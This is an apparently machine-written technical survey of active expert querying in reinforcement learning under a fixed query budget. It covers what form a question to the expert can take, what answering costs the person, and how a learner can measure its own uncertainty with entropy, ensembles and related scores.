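# Active querying of human experts in reinforcement learning under a fixed query budget

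## Why a learner asks an expert, and what limits the questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought in more. No one has to show it a correct answer, but it needs practice, often a huge amount. In a few words, a person who knows the task could tell it some of what it would otherwise learn through practice. In active querying, the agent picks out situations in which it is unsure and asks an expert what to do. Experts have little time, so the agent can ask only a fixed number of questions, and most of the difficulty is in choosing them well.

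### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

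For the best possible policy, the Q-values obey the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the state that follows, averaged over chance. An agent that does not know P or R can still use this relation, by nudging its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

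Suppose a robot can move left or right in a corridor of four cells, with a charger in cell 4. Reaching the charger brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move brings 0. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all Q-values starting at zero, the robot learns nothing until it first reaches the charger. Even then, only the last move gains value, and Q(3, right) becomes 0.5. If the robot goes straight to the charger on its next run, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q(2, right) rises to 0.225. On a third straight run, Q(1, right) reaches about 0.10. The values for cells 3, 2 and 1 are still below the correct ones of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, but moving right now has a higher value than moving left in all three cells.

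### Why rare rewards make learning slow

That first success can take a very long time. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) calculates how long for a chain of N states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step along the chain, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Until the agent gets there, every episode returns zero, so it has no reason to prefer either action. If it picks each with equal probability, it needs N − 1 correct choices in a row, and the expected number of failed episodes before the first success is 2^(N−1) − 1, which is 511 for ten states and 524,287 for twenty.

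If an expert names the correct action in one of those states, and the agent follows that answer whenever it is there, there is one fewer coin toss to get right and the expected number of failed episodes roughly halves. In the twenty-state chain, answers about five different states reduce that number to 16,383, about 1/32 of what it was.

This comparison overstates the expert's value, because the coin-tossing agent is a weak baseline. *EUBRL* (2025) discusses DeepSea, a grid with the same kind of difficulty, where agents that explore by adding random noise to their choices may need exponentially many episodes. Agents that explore optimistically, treating what they have not tried as promising, can solve it in the optimal number of episodes. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) explains an extra handicap for the noisy agents. Each move towards the treasure carries a small penalty, so until an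 agent has found the treasure, moving away from it looks like the best policy. A builder should probably try better exploration before asking an expert.

Better exploration does not always suffice, though. Earlier proofs had shown that when the value of a state is a weighted sum of d known features, some tasks need exponentially many samples from any learner working alone, however it explores. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL*, gave an algorithm that learns such tasks with an expert's help. It keeps every set of weights that fits the expert's answers so far and acts on the most optimistic one. If it reaches a state where no action satisfies the Bellman equation under those weights, the weights must be wrong, and it asks the expert about that state. Each answer rules out a new independent direction in a space of d + 1 dimensions,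 so the algorithm needs at most d + 1 queries. With noisy measurements the limit grows to about d times a logarithm, and it does not depend on the length of an episode. The remaining exploration takes only polynomially many samples, an exponential reduction compared with learning alone.

The proof assumes that the expert's values are linear in the features and that the agent can step back to the state it has just left. Few practical tasks are known to meet these conditions, and the proof guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the expert. Still, it is the clearest evidence that a few expert answers can help an agent more than any feasible amount of practice.

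### What an expert adds, and why answers are scarce

An expert can point to a good action before the agent has received any reward, and can steer it away from parts of the task that are useless or dangerous. A designer might instead make rewards more frequent by also rewarding signs of progress. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that such shaped rewards often reinforce behaviour that only tends to accompany success. Expert advice, by contrast, leaves the original reward as the measure of success.

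Each answer takes up an expert's time and interrupts whatever they were doing. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot makes mistakes if it asks for help too rarely and overloads the expert if it asks too often. The limit also applies when the expert isn't a person. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the budget represents either scarce human supervision or an expert controller that is expensive to run. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) uses a language model as the adviser and sets a price on every call in addition to a hard cap. The price gives the agent a reason to leave part of the budget unused, whereas under a cap alone, its only reason to hold back a question is that a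 better one may come up later.

More answers help only if the answers are good. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compared quotas of 5% and 10% for advice from humans. The 10% quota led to significantly better results when the advisers were fairly certain of their advice, but the benefit shrank as they became less certain.

### The budgeted query problem

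Put formally, the problem is this.

The agent is in an MDP whose transitions and rewards it can discover only by acting. It can also ask an expert about a state, and the expert returns one or more preferred actions. The agent has a fixed query budget B.

The goal is to find a policy π that maximises the expected return J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] using at most B queries over all of training.

In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) pose nearly the same problem, and also require the policy to handle varying numbers of objects and the agent to ask only when it needs to. They set the query budget B to 3 for one simplified Atari game and to 5 for their other two tasks. B limits the number of questions but not the number of training episodes. One agent may need ten times as many episodes as another even if both stay within five questions, so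 a fair comparison has to report the number of episodes as well as the number of questions.

Most methods for this problem go round the same loop:

1. **Act.** The agent plays some episodes with its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. **Measure uncertainty.** It gives each of those states a score for how unsure the policy is there.
3. **Choose a state.** Usually this is the one with the highest score.
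4. **Ask.** The expert answers, and the remaining budget falls by one.
5. **Learn from the answer.** The agent stores the advice and uses it, together with the rewards, in the next round of practice.

When the budget runs out, the agent carries on practising with the advice it has.

The second step involves two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience and more data can remove it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. A driving agent that has never taken a certain turning has epistemic uncertainty about it. If the agent has taken the turning a thousand times and met a traffic jam on half of them, its remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and the expert cannot predict the next jam either. An expert may still know which choice is safer, so the driving system mentioned above asks when either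 kind of uncertainty is high.

In the fifth step, advice can act as a hard or a soft constraint. The agent must obey a hard constraint wherever the advice applies. A soft constraint pushes the agent towards the advised action but lets it choose another, either with a penalty or with some probability. Golivand and colleagues use soft constraints so that an agent can learn from its rewards that a piece of advice is bad and drop it.

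### Why the choice of state matters

One test task in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) is controlling the traffic signals at two intersections, which has 256 states. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's policy is right in 236 of these states and wrong in 20, and that the agent can ask an expert five questions. If it asks about five different states chosen at random, its policy will be wrong in an average of 0.39 of them. There is a 66% chance that the policy is right in all five, in which case the agent uses its whole budget to confirm what it already does.

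If the same agent has a rough measure of uncertainty that places 16 of its 20 mistakes among its 40 most uncertain states, five questions drawn at random from those 40 will find two mistakes on average, and the chance of finding none drops to about 6%. The measure helps even though more than half of the states it flags contain no mistake.

The value of two corrections out of twenty depends on which two, because a mistake in a state that comes up every minute does far more harm than one in a state that comes up once a week. It also depends on how many states each answer covers, and Odom and Natarajan have the expert advise on whole groups of similar states at once. Searching for the best set of five states is impractical, since there are about 8.8 billion ways to choose five from 256. Picking them one at a time takes little computation and lets each answer influence the next question.

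Experiments show that the timing of advice can affect how much a fixed budget helps a student. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained agent gave a beginner at Pac-Man 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for roughly half the steps in one well-played episode. For the more capable of the two types of student, advice on the first 1,000 states made no significant difference compared with no advice. The same amount sped up learning significantly when the teacher saved it for important states in which the student was about to make a mistake. However, the teacher, rather than the student, chose when advice was given, and it had already mastered the game.

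A learner that chooses its own questions must rely on its half-formed estimates. Odom and Natarajan (2015), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper that predates another with the same title, compared asking about the most uncertain states with asking about random ones in a small grid world. With ten pieces of advice, the learner reached the goal in 33.3% of games when it asked about uncertain states and 9.9% when it asked about random ones. With five pieces, asking about uncertain states did worse (6.1% against 9.7%), as it did with three and with one. These percentages are small and have no error bars, so I would not read much into any single comparison, but budgets of three to five are the ones Golivand and colleagues use. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that taking advice from the start until it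 runs out does very well in deep reinforcement learning, particularly on small budgets, so a selection rule has to beat that baseline as well as random choice.

### Advice, imitation and inferred rewards

Three settings involve an expert and are easy to confuse. What separates them is the information the learner has.

In reinforcement learning with advice, the agent also receives its own reward, so it can check the expert's advice against what happens and can end up better than the expert. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, teachers that could score about 2,600 points advised students whose richer description of the game made about 3,800 possible. Two of the four ways of timing the advice helped these students significantly, none did harm, and the students went on to outscore their teachers.

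In imitation learning, the learner receives no reward. It copies the expert's actions and has no independent way to tell a good action from a bad one, so if the expert always brakes too late, the learner will too.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also starts from demonstrations, but the learner tries to infer the reward that explains them and then finds a policy for that reward. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In Odom and Natarajan's grid world, a reward of +10 at the goal and −1 everywhere else leads to the shortest path, and so does +50 at the goal and −2 everywhere else. A learner can therefore be uncertain about the reward without being uncertain about what to do. Kaufmann and colleagues add that IRL needs good demonstrations and struggles to outperform the person who gave them.

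### How the idea developed

Agents took advice before they chose their own questions. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch a learner and offer suggestions at any time, written in a simple programming language. The system added these to the agent's value function, where later experience could refine them. In Clouse's doctoral thesis, from the same year, the learner itself asked for help whenever its confidence in a state was low. Clouse estimated that confidence from the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state.

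The method for choosing questions came from classification, where the main expense is paying people to label examples. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994), Lewis and Gale had a program request labels for the news stories it was least sure how to classify. This method, which they named uncertainty sampling, reduced the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by as much as 500-fold. Savings on that scale are unlikely for a reinforcement learning agent. A text classifier can choose from existing stories, but an agent usually has to reach a state before it can ask about it, and each answer changes where it goes next.

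Torrey and Taylor studied the budget itself in 2013, with the teacher deciding when to give advice. Later methods, reviewed in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), let the student start the exchange, or let either side do so. In 2015 Odom and Natarajan combined these ideas in a learner that chose its own questions and received advice in reply, but it used inverse reinforcement learning, so it had no reward to check the advice against. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) let an agent with a reward choose its own queries, on the grounds that good policies tend to agree at a few critical points and differ harmlessly elsewhere, so only the critical points are worth an expert's time. Golivand and colleagues write that they were the first to study active advice seeking in direct policy learning, which is true only if demonstrations on request do not count as advice.

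Learners no longer ask questions only when they are uncertain. *When and What to Teach* (2026) presents a method for agents that operate websites. The method uses the record of past attempts to estimate whether a teacher could fix the current failure, and decides whether to ask based on that estimate.

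## What to ask for: an action, a set of actions or a rule

The builder of an agent must first decide what form the agent's questions take and what counts as an answer. The query budget B counts questions, so a question that yields one action for one state uses as much of the budget as one that yields a rule for hundreds of states.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. If the agent is unsure what to do when oxygen is low, it could ask an expert about that state in five ways.

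| What the agent asks for | What the expert might answer |
|---|---|
| The best action | Move up |
| Good and bad actions | Moving up is good, moving down is bad |
| An action and the reason for it | Move up, because oxygen is low |
| A demonstration | A recording of the expert playing on from here |
| A choice between two actions | Moving up is better than moving left |

### One action

The simplest request is for the best action in one state. The full Atari joystick has 18 actions, so an agent with no idea which is best gains log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, from a correct answer. The answer is short, but the expert first has to understand the situation. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) point out in *Give Me an Example Like This* that asking about an isolated state often means rewinding the task by several moments to give the expert context, which takes time and concentration.

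If the expert gives only a single action, such as "left", the agent can't tell whether going right would have been just as good or disastrous, or which other states the answer applies to. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) note in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that learners struggle to apply advice about one state to states they haven't met. In a large state space, the agent may never see exactly the same state again, which would make the answer almost worthless.

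### Preferred and avoided actions

Asking for a set of actions allows for ties. If both ways round an obstacle are fine, the expert lists both and the agent uses its own rewards to choose between them. Golivand and colleagues accept a set of preferred actions and treat every other action as non-preferred. That keeps the answer short, but it puts a slightly slow action in the same class as one that ends the game. A separate list of avoided actions would distinguish the two and leave unlisted actions unclassified. It would also suit an expert who knows what is dangerous but not what is best. However, the expert would have to consider more actions before answering.

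An agent can also build up such lists from verdicts on its own behaviour. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), a person watches a robot act and presses a button for "good" or "bad". If Δ is the number of good verdicts minus the number of bad ones for an action in a state, the robot estimates the probability that the action is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

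where C is its trust in the teacher, here 0.9. One good verdict gives 0.9, two give about 0.99, and one bad verdict gives 0.1. A good and a bad verdict cancel out and give 0.5. Pressing a button takes little effort, but each press covers only one action, and the robot has to try the action first. Verdicts are therefore a poor way to prevent a dangerous first attempt.

### An action with the reason for it

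A reason extends an answer to other states. Golivand and colleagues define advice as a pair

α = (φ, A_adv)

where φ is a condition on the state and A_adv is a set of preferred actions. The advice applies in every state that satisfies φ. They describe each state by predicates, which are short statements about objects that are either true or false, and they call the condition an abstraction because it drops the predicates that don't matter.

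Their Seaquest example has eight predicates. Six concern two divers: each is visible, and the submarine is deeper than each and to the right of each. The other two are that the submarine faces left and that its oxygen is low. The expert says "move up" and marks only "oxygen low" as relevant. The advice is φ = {oxygen low}, A_adv = {move up}, and it applies to every low-oxygen state, wherever the divers are. If the expert marks nothing, φ defaults to the conjunction of all eight predicates.

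Eight true-or-false predicates have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The default condition covers one, and "oxygen low" covers 128. Some of these combinations cannot occur in the game, but "oxygen low" still applies whether a scene has no divers or five. Each predicate the expert leaves out can double the number of combinations the answer covers, so even a budget of five questions can make a difference. In Golivand and colleagues' tests, advice with conditions also led to better policies than actions alone.

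Studies of related problems suggest the same. Guo and colleagues had a teacher explain the actions it advised and found that students learned faster, even when the teacher was imperfect. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) found that a robot learned concepts faster when it could ask people which features were relevant.

A rule with an overly broad condition repeats its mistake wherever the condition applies, whereas a wrong answer about one state does harm only in that state. Golivand and colleagues removed the threats from their version of Seaquest. In the full game, a shark may be directly above the submarine when oxygen runs low, and "move up" is then wrong although the condition holds. The agent may not ask about such states again, because following the advice makes its policy look certain there.

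The expert could narrow the condition to "oxygen low and nothing directly above", but only if the agent has a predicate for what is above it. In Golivand and colleagues' simplest description of another Atari game, Kangaroo, the only predicates are "on a ladder", "left of a ladder" and "right of a ladder", so an expert can't make advice depend on the distance to the ladder. A builder could also test a condition before storing it, by showing the expert a recorded state that satisfies it but differs from the original state in most other ways. This uses a second query, which is probably worthwhile for a rule that will cover a large part of the task. Even sound advice can backfire if the agent handles it badly, as a rule about climbing ladders did in Kangaroo.

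### A whole episode

A demonstration gives the agent dozens of states and actions in the order that leads to the goal, and the expert doesn't have to explain anything. But it takes much longer than naming an action, and many of its steps may cover what the agent already knows. It also doesn't show which steps mattered or which alternatives would have worked just as well.

EARLY, the method that Hou, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the agent choose where each demonstration starts. It works as follows:

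1. The agent plays an episode from a random starting point.
2. At each step it computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the gap between the value it expected and the value that the next step implied. The uncertainty of the episode is the average size of δ, ignoring its sign. Errors of −3, 1 and 2 give an uncertainty of 2.
3. The agent keeps a list of its most recent starting points, about 20 of them, with their uncertainties.
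4. If the newest episode ranks near the top of the list and some budget remains, the agent asks for a demonstration from the most uncertain starting point on the list. "Near the top" meant the top 35%, 40% or 55%, depending on the task.
5. The agent adds the demonstration to its training data and carries on.

These thresholds let the agent ask often. If uncertainties came in random order, an agent with a 35% threshold would use up a budget of 60 demonstrations in about 170 episodes. The rule therefore affects where the demonstrations start more than when the agent asks.

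The researchers tested EARLY on three simulated navigation tasks, with a path-planning program as the expert and a budget of 60 demonstrations. EARLY matched the expert on all three. On the easiest task, it needed about 40,000 steps of practice. I-ARLD, which asks about isolated states, needed about 80,000, and DDPG-LfD, which receives all its demonstrations before training, needed about 97,000. Neither matched the expert on the two harder tasks.

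Eighteen people then taught all three methods the easiest task with a joystick. Policies trained with EARLY converged in 22% fewer steps than those trained with I-ARLD and 42% fewer than those trained with DDPG-LfD. EARLY also took 72% less of the participants' time than I-ARLD and 54% less than DDPG-LfD. On the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated EARLY's mental demand at 4.6, compared with 8.3 and 9.1 for the other two methods. The other workload scores did not differ significantly.

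For DDPG-LfD, the participants had to choose starting points themselves, and they disagreed about what the agent needed. Half spread the points evenly, and only four looked for critical positions. This is a good argument for letting the agent choose where to start. The argument for asking for whole episodes is weaker, because EARLY and I-ARLD also differ in how they choose their questions, and DDPG-LfD uses a different learning algorithm.

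A method with a simpler order of questions has since outperformed EARLY. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), the agent first asks for demonstrations that start near the goal, then for ones that start further away. Twenty-six people, in two equal groups, each gave ten successful demonstrations of a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle. The easy-to-hard order took a median of 61% less time than EARLY and led to 5 failed attempts, compared with 11 for EARLY.

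Part of the time saving may have little to do with teaching. Time was measured from the start of training, so it included any waiting between questions. Demonstrations that start near the goal are also shorter. Perceived workload did not differ significantly, which the researchers attributed to an awkward joystick. Still, eight of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group noticed the progression, while only one of the 13 in the other group realised that EARLY was asking where it lacked confidence, so the rest could hardly adapt their teaching to its questions.

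### A choice between two actions

An expert who cannot name the best action may still recognise the better of two. The answer carries at most one bit, and "better" does not mean "good", since both options may be poor. It is also unreliable when the options are close. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, model the probability that a person picks action 1 over action 2 as

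1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)]))

where β measures how accurate the person is. With β = 1, a difference in value of 2 gives the right answer 88% of the time and a difference of 0.2 only 55%.

Their agent asks only if the answer is likely to improve what it does next. Suppose a self-driving car is stuck behind a slow one, and its passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 2 to a cautious one, and slowing down is worth 4 and 8. If the car doesn't ask, either action is worth 6 on average. With a reliable answer, it gets 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9 and a gain of 3. The car asks when this gain exceeds a threshold set by the builder. A correct implementation averages over the possible passengers before picking the best action, as this example does. The formula printed in the paper picks the best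 action for each passenger first, so the gain always cancels to zero.

Twenty-two people answered such questions in a driving simulation. The method asked 8.2 questions on average and never repeated one on consecutive steps. A comparison method that queried whenever it was uncertain averaged 10.3 questions, 8.5 of them repeats. Participants also agreed more strongly that the new method asked at the important decision points (5.3 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). The researchers caution that people find it hard to compare continuous movements, such as joint angles, and that the car needs its answer immediately.

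Comparisons of whole trajectories have a further ambiguity. If one path takes a cup of coffee closer to a person and another takes it closer to a laptop, the robot cannot tell from the person's choice which distance mattered. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot name the features it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on them. The robot then treats the answer as evidence about those features only. The reward is unknown in their setting, so the robot infers it from the answers. In a user study, the inferred reward improved significantly when the robot named the features, and also when it aimed questions at features that earlier teaching had covered badly.

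### The cost to the person who answers

Each comparison takes little effort, but the total effort can be high, even though researchers often call comparisons a low-effort form of feedback. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants compared pairs of settings for an assistive robot and completed only about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, barely enough to model their preferences. The researchers reported severe fatigue. Participants who described what they wanted in their own words used 73 words on average.

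Comparing the forms fairly therefore requires a cost per answer as well as a number of answers. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) assumes a cost of 20 for a comparison, 50 for a demonstration by an experienced teacher and 200 for one by a novice, so one demonstration equals 2.5 to 10 comparisons. *Beyond Labels* (2026) instead measured how long people took to answer and chose questions by the information gained per second. In its image-classification task, accuracy rose faster when people ranked or selected from several items than when they labelled one at a time. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for advice to a reinforcement learning agent.

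Queries also interrupt the expert. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed their robot for a teacher who has other work to do. It asks for attention only when no action in its current state has been judged good more often than bad and it has taken a minimum number of actions since its last request. In simulation, the robot asked for feedback on 19 actions over 100 episodes, compared with 185 for a version that asked at fixed intervals, and its learning curve was 11% better.

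Twelve people then taught a physical robot to sort cups while copying out lists of words. They copied 136 words on average when the robot chose when to ask, 120 when it asked at fixed intervals and 77 when they had to decide when to check on it. Monitoring the robot was evidently more disruptive than being interrupted. The robot took only twelve actions under each method, too few to show any difference in learning. The differences in how annoying people found it were not significant.

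*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with 18 people who taught a household robot about their belongings while tidying up. On a seven-point scale, the effort of working out what the robot still needed to know fell from 4.7 to below 3 when the robot asked questions. Questions during the task required less recall than questions afterwards (3.6 against 5.3) but seemed to interrupt people more (3.2 against 2.3, a borderline significant difference). Eleven people preferred questions during the task and five preferred them afterwards, so a builder might let the expert postpone an answer.

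Agents should also accept advice they did not ask for. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had people in virtual reality judge how a robot moved around them. The feedback people volunteered reflected how safe they felt more closely than the feedback the system requested.

An agent can take a person's limits into account when choosing what to ask. In *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner* (Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova, 2019), a learner can ask for a label, an example or the relevant features at each turn, or ask nothing. Asking for a label uses 1 unit of the budget, and the other two kinds of question use 2. The learner scores each option on its likely benefit, the budget used, the time left and the time since its last question. It learned how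 to weigh these factors from three sessions in which one of the researchers asked the questions.

With plenty of time and budget, the agent asked 134 questions, while the two versions that ignored these limits asked 22 and 9. It learned more accurately than all its rivals in three of four conditions and tied with one of them in the fourth, where only the budget was tight. The task was recognising objects in images. The costs were the researchers' guesses at mental effort, so the study shows that an agent can plan around stated limits, but not what a real person's limits are.

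### Choosing a form

For a budget of about three to ten questions, a builder should usually ask the expert for a condition and a set of actions, because no other short answer covers as many states. The case for this is stronger when the state space is large, provided the agent describes states in terms the expert understands. If the agent has only pixels or joint angles, the expert has no usable terms for writing a condition, and demonstrations are better for any task the expert can perform.

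When an expert cannot name the exact action, the right form of query depends on what they know. Someone who can do the task but not explain it should demonstrate it. Someone who knows only what is dangerous can list actions to avoid. Comparisons suit people who can judge options but not come up with them. Each comparison yields at most one bit, so comparisons need a larger query budget.

A builder can also mix forms of query. The researcher who taught Bullard and colleagues' learner always asked within the first five turns which features mattered, then used most of the remaining budget on the type of question that took the least budget to ask.

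## Measuring how unsure the learner is

The agent can't check its choices against the right answers, so it has to judge where it is unsure using a score computed from its own estimates and experience. Every known score leads it to ask some unnecessary questions or miss some of its mistakes.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

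The sum runs over all actions a. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest, at log |A|, if all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69 for two actions and 2.89 for the 18 actions of the Atari joystick. If some states offer more actions than others, dividing each state's entropy by its maximum makes the values comparable. Entropy takes almost no computation, and Golivand and colleagues use it to choose which states to ask about.

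However, a learner that picks the action with the highest Q-value has no probabilities to put into the formula. Its chosen action has probability 1, so its entropy is zero everywhere. Golivand and colleagues define their learned policy in this way and do not specify how they obtain the probabilities. The usual solution is a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b, and T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the best action. If two actions have Q-values of 4 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the better action a probability of 95% and an entropy of 0.19. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers that probability to 73% and raises the entropy to 0.58.

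A sensible temperature depends on the size of the rewards. After three straight runs to the charger, the robot in the four-cell corridor has values of about 0.88, 0.45 and 0.10 for moving right from cells 3, 2 and 1, and zero for moving left. It already makes the correct move in every cell, yet at a temperature of 1 its entropy is between 0.61 and 0.69, close to the maximum. At a temperature of 0.1, entropy is 0.002 in cell 3 and 0.58 in cell 1, which shows much more clearly where the robot has learned least.

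With two actions, the temperature changes the entropies but not how the states rank by entropy, while with three or more it can change which state the agent asks about. Suppose one state has Q-values of (5, 5, 0) and another has (5, 4, 4). At a temperature of 1, their entropies are 0.71 and 0.98, so the agent asks about (5, 4, 4). At 0.25, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.18, so it asks about (5, 5, 0). Reproducing a result that relies on entropy therefore requires knowing the temperature.

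Fixed entropy cut-offs don't transfer well either. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025), which covers tasks where decisions don't affect later ones, tried cut-offs ranging from 1.5 to 9, with a different set for each of its three datasets.

The more serious problem is that two actions can have similar Q-values either because the agent has learned that they are equally good or because it has learned nothing about either.

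### Disagreement between value estimates

An ensemble can separate these cases. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced RCMP, a method in which one neural network has several output layers, or heads. Each head makes its own estimate of every Q-value. The heads start from different random weights and can train on different random selections of the agent's experience. Where the agent has plenty of experience, their estimates converge. Elsewhere they still reflect their different starting points. The uncertainty of a state is the variance between the heads, averaged over the actions:

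u(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a)]

where h is the number of heads. The agent acts on the heads' average.

Training h separate networks would take about h times as much computation as training one. Heads on a single network share all the earlier layers, so each adds relatively few parameters. Da Silva and colleagues tried between 2 and 100 heads in a grid world and averaged the results over 200 runs. Uncertainty always fell during training, but with two heads it sometimes jumped when the agent met new situations, while with 100 the curve was smooth. They used five heads in their learning experiments, where RCMP matched or beat the other ways of timing advice. Varying the number of heads tested how steady the score is, but not whether the agent is wrong more often in states with high scores.

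Averaging the variance over actions can also mislead. If the heads disagree about only one of 18 actions, with a variance of 9, the score for the state is just 0.5. The score can also be high when the heads disagree about how good a state is but agree about what to do there. Suppose half the heads estimate (5, 1) for two actions and the other half estimate (9, 5). The variance is 4 for each action, but every head rates the first action 4 higher than the second. Taking the variance of the difference between the two actions avoids this, since it is zero here. That isn't possible in the version of RCMP for learners whose heads estimate only the value of each state, not of each action.

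### Four states compared

The table compares entropy and ensemble variance for two actions and four heads. Entropy is calculated from the heads' average Q-values at a temperature of 1. Variance is calculated by dividing by the number of heads.

| State | Estimates of the four heads | Entropy | Variance | Would an answer help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All (5, 5), correctly | 0.69 | 0 | No, the actions are equally good |
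| B | (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 0.69 | 1 | Yes |
| C | All (4, 1), correctly | 0.19 | 0 | No |
| D | All (4, 1), wrongly | 0.19 | 0 | Yes |

Entropy is the same in A and B, so an agent that relies on it may waste a question on the harmless tie in A. Ensemble variance picks out only B. Neither score distinguishes the mistake in D from the correct choice in C.

States like D can easily arise, because the heads share most of a network and learn from much the same experience. If the better action happens to turn out badly the few times the agent tries it, every head will learn to avoid it, and adding more heads would not help. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes a related failure. If the teacher is absent early in training, the student may settle on a poor policy and become so confident in it that it doesn't ask for advice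 when the teacher arrives.

### Dropout, learned noise and return variance

Dropout turns off a random subset of a network's units on each pass, so repeated passes over the same state give different Q-values. Their variance can replace the variance between heads as the measure of uncertainty. The extra randomness can harm a reinforcement learner, so Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the dropout in a second network. They train it on the same samples and targets as the learner, drop 20% of the units and make 100 passes for each state. The second network and the repeated passes add computation, but the learner's design doesn't have to change, and the second network can be turned off once the query budget runs out.

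Some learners explore by adding noise to the weights of their last layer and learning how much noise to add. As Ilhan and colleagues explain, such a learner can compute the variance of a Q-value directly:

Var[Q(s, a)] = Σ φⱼ(s)² · σⱼ² + σ_b²

Here φⱼ(s) are the network's features for the state, σⱼ² are the noise variances of their weights, and σ_b² is the noise variance of the constant term. The state's score is the variance for the action with the highest Q-value. Computing the score takes almost no extra computation if the learner already explores in this way, but the score generally shrinks as the learner converges, even if it converges on a bad policy.

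A variance network has two outputs for each action, a mean μ and a variance σ². Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using it to decide when to ask. The network learns from a loss that includes the terms

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

where y is the target value. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for missing the target but increases the second term, and the sum is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. If an action returns 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the network should learn a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. The variance stays at 25 however often the agent tries the action, because it is aleatoric. In a state unlike any in its training data, the network has no basis for its estimate of the variance.

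Singi and colleagues similarly use the variance of the return, reasoning that an expert can help less when the outcome is certain. That holds only if the certain outcome is good, because a robot that falls down the stairs every time has a return variance of zero even though an expert could help it.

### Novelty and distance

An agent can also score a state by how unfamiliar it is, without using Q-values. Random network distillation starts with two networks that have random weights. One stays fixed, and the other is trained to reproduce the fixed network's outputs on the states the agent visits. The squared difference between their outputs is small for familiar states and large for new ones. The method adds two networks, but scoring a state needs only one pass through each. Da Silva and colleagues object to a related measure, the number of visits to a state, because it does not necessarily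 match how unsure the learner's model is and can lead to unnecessary questions.

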